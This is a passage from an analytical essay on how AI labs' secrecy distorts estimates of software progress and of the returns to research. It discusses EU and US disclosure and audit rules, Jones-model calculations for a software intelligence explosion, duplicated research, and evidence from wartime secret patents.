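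The other corrections would also have worked poorly. In 1996 the number of officially disclosed GCHQ inventions in this field was zero, so dividing it by any disclosure share would still have given zero. A correction for delay can enlarge a small count, but it can't detect a field in which nothing has been disclosed. Even internal records can give the wrong date. Ellis notes that Williamson wrote up the key exchange long after he thought of it.

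Deciding whether two ideas are the same takes judgement too. Cocks's method uses the same number as both modulus and exponent, while RSA allows a choice of exponent. Ellis considers the differences superficial, but a stricter analyst might count two inventions. In the example with 12 and 20 ideas, a stricter standard that reduced the overlap from eight to six would raise the estimated total from 30 to 40.

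A secret invention may also have no practical effect. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports that GCHQ seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided, correctly in Cocks's view, that it was too expensive at the time. A count of inventions should include the method, but a bound based on performance would leave it out, which is right if the question is how much capability someone has gained from secret work. Analysts therefore need to decide whether they are measuring how many ideas there are or the benefit from using them.

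### Disclosures that would replace estimation

Some of the missing figures may soon be in government files. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to document each model they put on the European market. They can use the *Model Documentation Form*, which sets out how much detail each recipient should get.

| Information | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
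|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture (about 20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key design choices and the reasons for them (about 100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

Twenty words are enough to reveal that a model is a mixture of experts, but not to explain a new way of routing tokens. The form's example is "a transformer architecture", which would fit nearly every language model of the past eight years. The compute figure is more promising because, with accurate figures for closed models, officials could compare capability with compute without relying on outsiders' guesses and put a much tighter bound on what hidden methods contribute.

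The public won't see these figures by default. Under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office gets the information only if it asks, may ask only for what it strictly needs for its tasks, and must protect trade secrets. Companies keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, so the details should survive. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of this information but doesn't require it.

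The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and included questions about how the companies train their models, Borak reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). However, a spokesman quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright.

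Officials can examine a model much more closely when they evaluate it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, weights and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The access must be proportionate to the aims of the evaluation, and any independent experts must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission says it prefers to check compliance through informal "technical compliance dialogues", so full inspections may be rare. A few European officials could therefore know how the leading models work while outside analysts still have to rely on estimates.

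In the United States, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors are to monitor "model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

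Auditors could answer some of the most useful questions without revealing a design, although these commitments don't require them to study architecture. For instance, an auditor could certify how much compute a company used to train a model, or how many of the model's mechanisms had no public precedent when the company first used them. If auditors certified the second figure every year, analysts could see whether permanent secrecy was growing, which they can't learn from disclosures alone.

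Much would depend on what auditors were allowed to ask. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the limits METR faced when it questioned AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Every question needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether any models had architectures that let them reason in "neuralese", or internal numbers instead of English. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use such architectures. If their answers are accurate, they rule out one major hidden change, but METR had no way to look for changes it hadn't thought of. It couldn't even ask the companies to describe their training process in detail.

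In a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra recalls a friend comparing this to a security audit by someone who can't see the building's blueprints and has to ask whether anyone knows of unlocked doors. A list of specific questions has the same weakness as a component estimate, since both depend on knowing in advance what to look for.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, offers the most complete alternative. It proposes "total research transparency" as part of a US-China agreement to regulate frontier AI jointly. Cotra explains that everyone could see roughly what a lab's researchers can see, including training code, scaling curves and architecture designs. Anyone could also run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain protected.

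Analysts would then have little need for the corrections described here. They could date an innovation from its first test, measure its gain at several scales, and see which published ideas labs had tried and dropped. They could also count the failures, which would help them tell a shortage of good ideas from a shortage of attempts.

Cotra supports full transparency but calls it "a very tall order", because the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks a more limited system based on outside auditing is the most likely result. Full transparency might also reduce the rate of invention that analysts are trying to measure, because labs would have less reason to pay for research if competitors could copy every discovery immediately.

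## Does correcting for secrecy change the estimated returns to research?

Analysts estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Counting hidden innovations raises the estimate of efficiency growth, and therefore r. But researchers who stop publishing also drop out of the usual measures of effort. Counting them can bring r back down, so correcting for secrecy can raise or lower the estimate overall.

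### Why a value above 1 matters

The formula comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is efficiency, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent β says how quickly gains get harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ says how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore

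r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort.

If effort has grown steadily for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so either measure will do.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency, A, would let twice as many AI researchers run on those chips. Research effort would be proportional to A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as A rises.

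Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months, and the model predicts infinite efficiency after about 41 months, though in reality something would stop the growth first. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

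### Hidden results and hidden effort

The table shows how r changes in an illustrative example. Growth compounds, so r is the ratio of the logarithms of the yearly factors. In the top row, r is ln(1.3) / ln(1.6).

| What the analyst counts | Efficiency growth per year | Effort growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible results and visible effort | 1.3× | 1.6× | 0.56 |
| All results, but only visible effort | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.0 |
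| All results and all effort | 1.6× | 2.2× | 0.60 |

Correcting only for hidden results raises the estimated returns to AI research to right at the threshold. Counting the hidden effort as well removes nearly all of that increase.

If total effort had grown 2.5× a year, r would have been 0.51, lower than before any correction. The break-even point here is about 2.3×. In general, let a and e be the visible growth rates of efficiency and effort, on a logarithmic scale, and let hₐ and hₑ be what secrecy hides from each. The corrected value is

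r = (a + hₐ) / (e + hₑ),

which is higher than the uncorrected a/e only if hₐ/hₑ is greater than a/e.

As with counts of innovations, a constant hidden share does not bias measured growth in research effort. If true effort grew 2.2× a year, the visible share would have to shrink by 27% a year for visible effort to grow only 1.6×, for example from 80% to 31% over three years.

Cumulative effort also responds slowly to a hiring boom. If annual effort had long grown 1.6× a year and then sped up to 2.2×, cumulative effort would grow about 1.8× in the first year and 2.0× in the second. An analyst who immediately used 2.2× for the growth of cumulative effort would underestimate r.

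### What the published estimates count as effort

Most published estimates measure research effort in ways that secrecy can distort. Epoch AI measured effort in computer vision and three other kinds of software by counting people who had published relevant papers. All four central estimates of r were above 1, though with wide uncertainty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the number of human researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

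In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made two estimates for language models, one of them based on the number of published papers on natural language processing and deep learning. The central value of that estimate was again above 1, and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

Publication counts probably make the estimate of r too high if frontier labs have hired quickly while publishing less. The end-to-end efficiency figures can include gains from unpublished methods, while the effort figures leave out the people who developed them. But the bias could be small, or could even make the estimate too low. The 2024 study that supplied the efficiency figure for language models could only use models whose developers disclosed their size and training text. Many papers on language processing also do nothing to make frontier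 models more efficient, so the number of papers may have grown faster than useful effort.

The statistical method also affects whether the estimated returns are too high or too low. Erdil and colleagues warn that patent counts can change with the law even when research doesn't. Using them to measure effort can make effort seem to have little influence on progress, which would make the estimate of λ too low. Paper counts have the same weakness when labs change their publication policies. If visible effort grew more slowly than actual effort, dividing growth rates would overestimate r, but a regression on the same data could underestimate it.

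Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publicly record every test of a proposed change, so secrecy isn't a problem. The researchers estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, but simply dividing the growth rates gave about 2.4. The choice of method changed the estimate almost threefold, more than hidden effort did in the illustrative example.

Ho and Whitfill's other estimate avoids publications. It uses OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025, so it includes researchers who never publish. They calculate

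r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L),

where g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff. The weight ε is the share of research spending that goes on compute. They put it at about 0.67, partly because OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. If efficiency grew 3× a year, r comes to about 0.96.

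This estimate leaves out everyone outside OpenAI, although OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work. Ho and Whitfill think academia's staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the labs', so including them would lower the estimated growth of total effort and raise r. The size of this correction depends on how useful outside ideas are at the frontier, and Ho and Whitfill note that many may not work at frontier scale.

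### What a faster rate of progress does

All these estimates for language models assume that efficiency improves by about 3× a year. In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that this is probably too low, crediting Eth and Davidson with the point. Ho's best guess is 10×, which Ho expects would raise estimates of r several-fold. The simple formula gives an increase closer to twofold, since ln(10) / ln(3) is about 2.1.

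The table applies the formula to OpenAI's inputs, using several rates from Ho's range. The last column makes a further adjustment that Ho and Whitfill recommend, because in a software intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly but the compute for their experiments would not. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, doubling the researchers alone raises total input by only about 26%, and the effective r is a third as large.

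| Efficiency gain per year | r | r with experiment compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The rate of progress is so uncertain that r could be well below the threshold or well above it. Much of this uncertainty comes from secrecy about training compute rather than about ideas. Labs would probably improve estimates of r more by publishing how much compute they used for each model than by publishing a complete list of their inventions.

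A 10× rate of progress also has to be compared with the growth in research effort over the same period. Ho suspects that progress may have accelerated in recent years, as labs put more work into post-training. Dividing a recent rate of progress by an older, slower rate of hiring would make r too high.

Ho also gives a reason to think the estimates are already too high. Part of the measured progress comes from using scale-dependent innovations in larger training runs, but the existing models count it as the result of research effort. If larger training runs accounted for half of a 10× yearly gain (on a logarithmic scale), r would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, even before adjusting for limited experiment compute. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out.

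### When secrecy lowers the return itself

Besides distorting the measurement of r, secrecy can reduce the true value of r for the field, because labs that don't share results repeat each other's work.

Suppose five labs have 100 researchers each and all need the same five ideas, each of which takes 100 researchers a year to find. If the labs publish, each can work on a different idea, and after one year every lab has all five. If they keep their results secret, each lab needs five years, and the field uses 2,500 researcher-years instead of 500.

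This waste slows progress but doesn't necessarily change r. If every lab doubles in size, they all finish in half the time, with or without secrecy. The return r falls only if duplication increases as the field grows, for example because most of the extra researchers work at new labs that have to rediscover what older labs know. If doubling total effort produces only 50% more distinct work, an r of 1.0 falls to 0.58.

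In the Jones model, duplicated research appears as a lower λ. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at once, which economists call "stepping on toes". A shortage of good ideas would show up in β instead, so a low r caused by duplication isn't evidence of one. Unlike a shortage of ideas, duplication can be reversed if labs start publishing again.

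A return estimated for the whole field could also be too low for a single lab that automates its research, because thousands of copies of one AI system could share their results with each other while keeping them from rivals. But the copies could still hinder each other. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers may be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

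### How quickly ideas spread anyway

Labs waste less effort if ideas leak quickly. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in an April 2026 article for Epoch AI. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture. DeepMind published the details the same day the team published its paper.

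The copy scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, though it probably used only about half as much training compute. The academics had reproduced the general approach, but the details DeepMind hadn't disclosed may still have mattered a lot.

Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if that is true, OpenAI's lead was probably longer than two weeks, since it had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement.

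In both cases, rivals knew that something remarkable was possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, in that once one lab has succeeded, others try harder to do the same. A new form of attention that halves training costs gives rivals no such signal, because customers see the same answers and the lab can keep the savings to itself. These examples are therefore better evidence of how fast new abilities spread than of how fast hidden architectural ideas do.

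Architectural ideas are more likely to spread when researchers talk to each other or change jobs. Ho notes that people move from leading labs to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, and vice versa. A researcher who moves can tell a new employer which idea worked and which ten failed, so that it doesn't repeat the failures.

Fast copying greatly reduces the effort wasted on repetition but doesn't eliminate it, because copying also takes effort. Suppose that one lab spends 100 units of effort to find an idea, and four rivals who know roughly what to look for spend 20 each to reproduce it. The field spends 180 units in total, 44% of it on repetition. If each rival had to find the idea independently, the total would be 500 units, with 80% spent on repetition.

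Smaller labs' spending suggests that much work remains even when there is plenty to copy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments will be original research, so we can't treat all of that compute as duplication.

Secrecy also gives labs more reason to pay for research, because rivals can't immediately copy the results. The field might therefore get less from each researcher under secrecy but employ more of them, and r measures only the first effect.

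### Evidence from wartime patents

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. It lifted them in bulk when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross used this episode to study how secrecy affects later invention.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies affected by secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the technologies the orders covered, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. Some companies temporarily stopped patenting altogether, according to Gross's summary of the study. Patents that had stayed secret for long periods also received fewer citations from later patents. Citing an earlier version of the study, the American technology-policy think tank ITIF reported in its *Fact of the Week* (2019) that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than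 those filed in 1940, which had generally been secret for longer.

Gross concludes that secrecy impeded follow-on innovation. This supports the idea that secrecy can lower the true return to research, but citations are an imperfect measure of the loss. An engineer who unknowingly reinvented a secret device couldn't have cited it, so a missing citation might reflect duplicated work rather than an invention that never happened. Companies that patented less in a field might have stopped inventing there or kept inventing without applying for patents.

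The results also don't transfer directly to AI labs. The government's orders stopped companies from selling their inventions, which gave them a reason to leave the field. AI labs choose secrecy because it helps them profit from their ideas, which encourages them to keep working in the field. The loss of follow-on work is more likely to occur in AI too, since outsiders can't build on methods they don't know about. That loss may be smaller, though, because AI researchers can take what they know to another lab.
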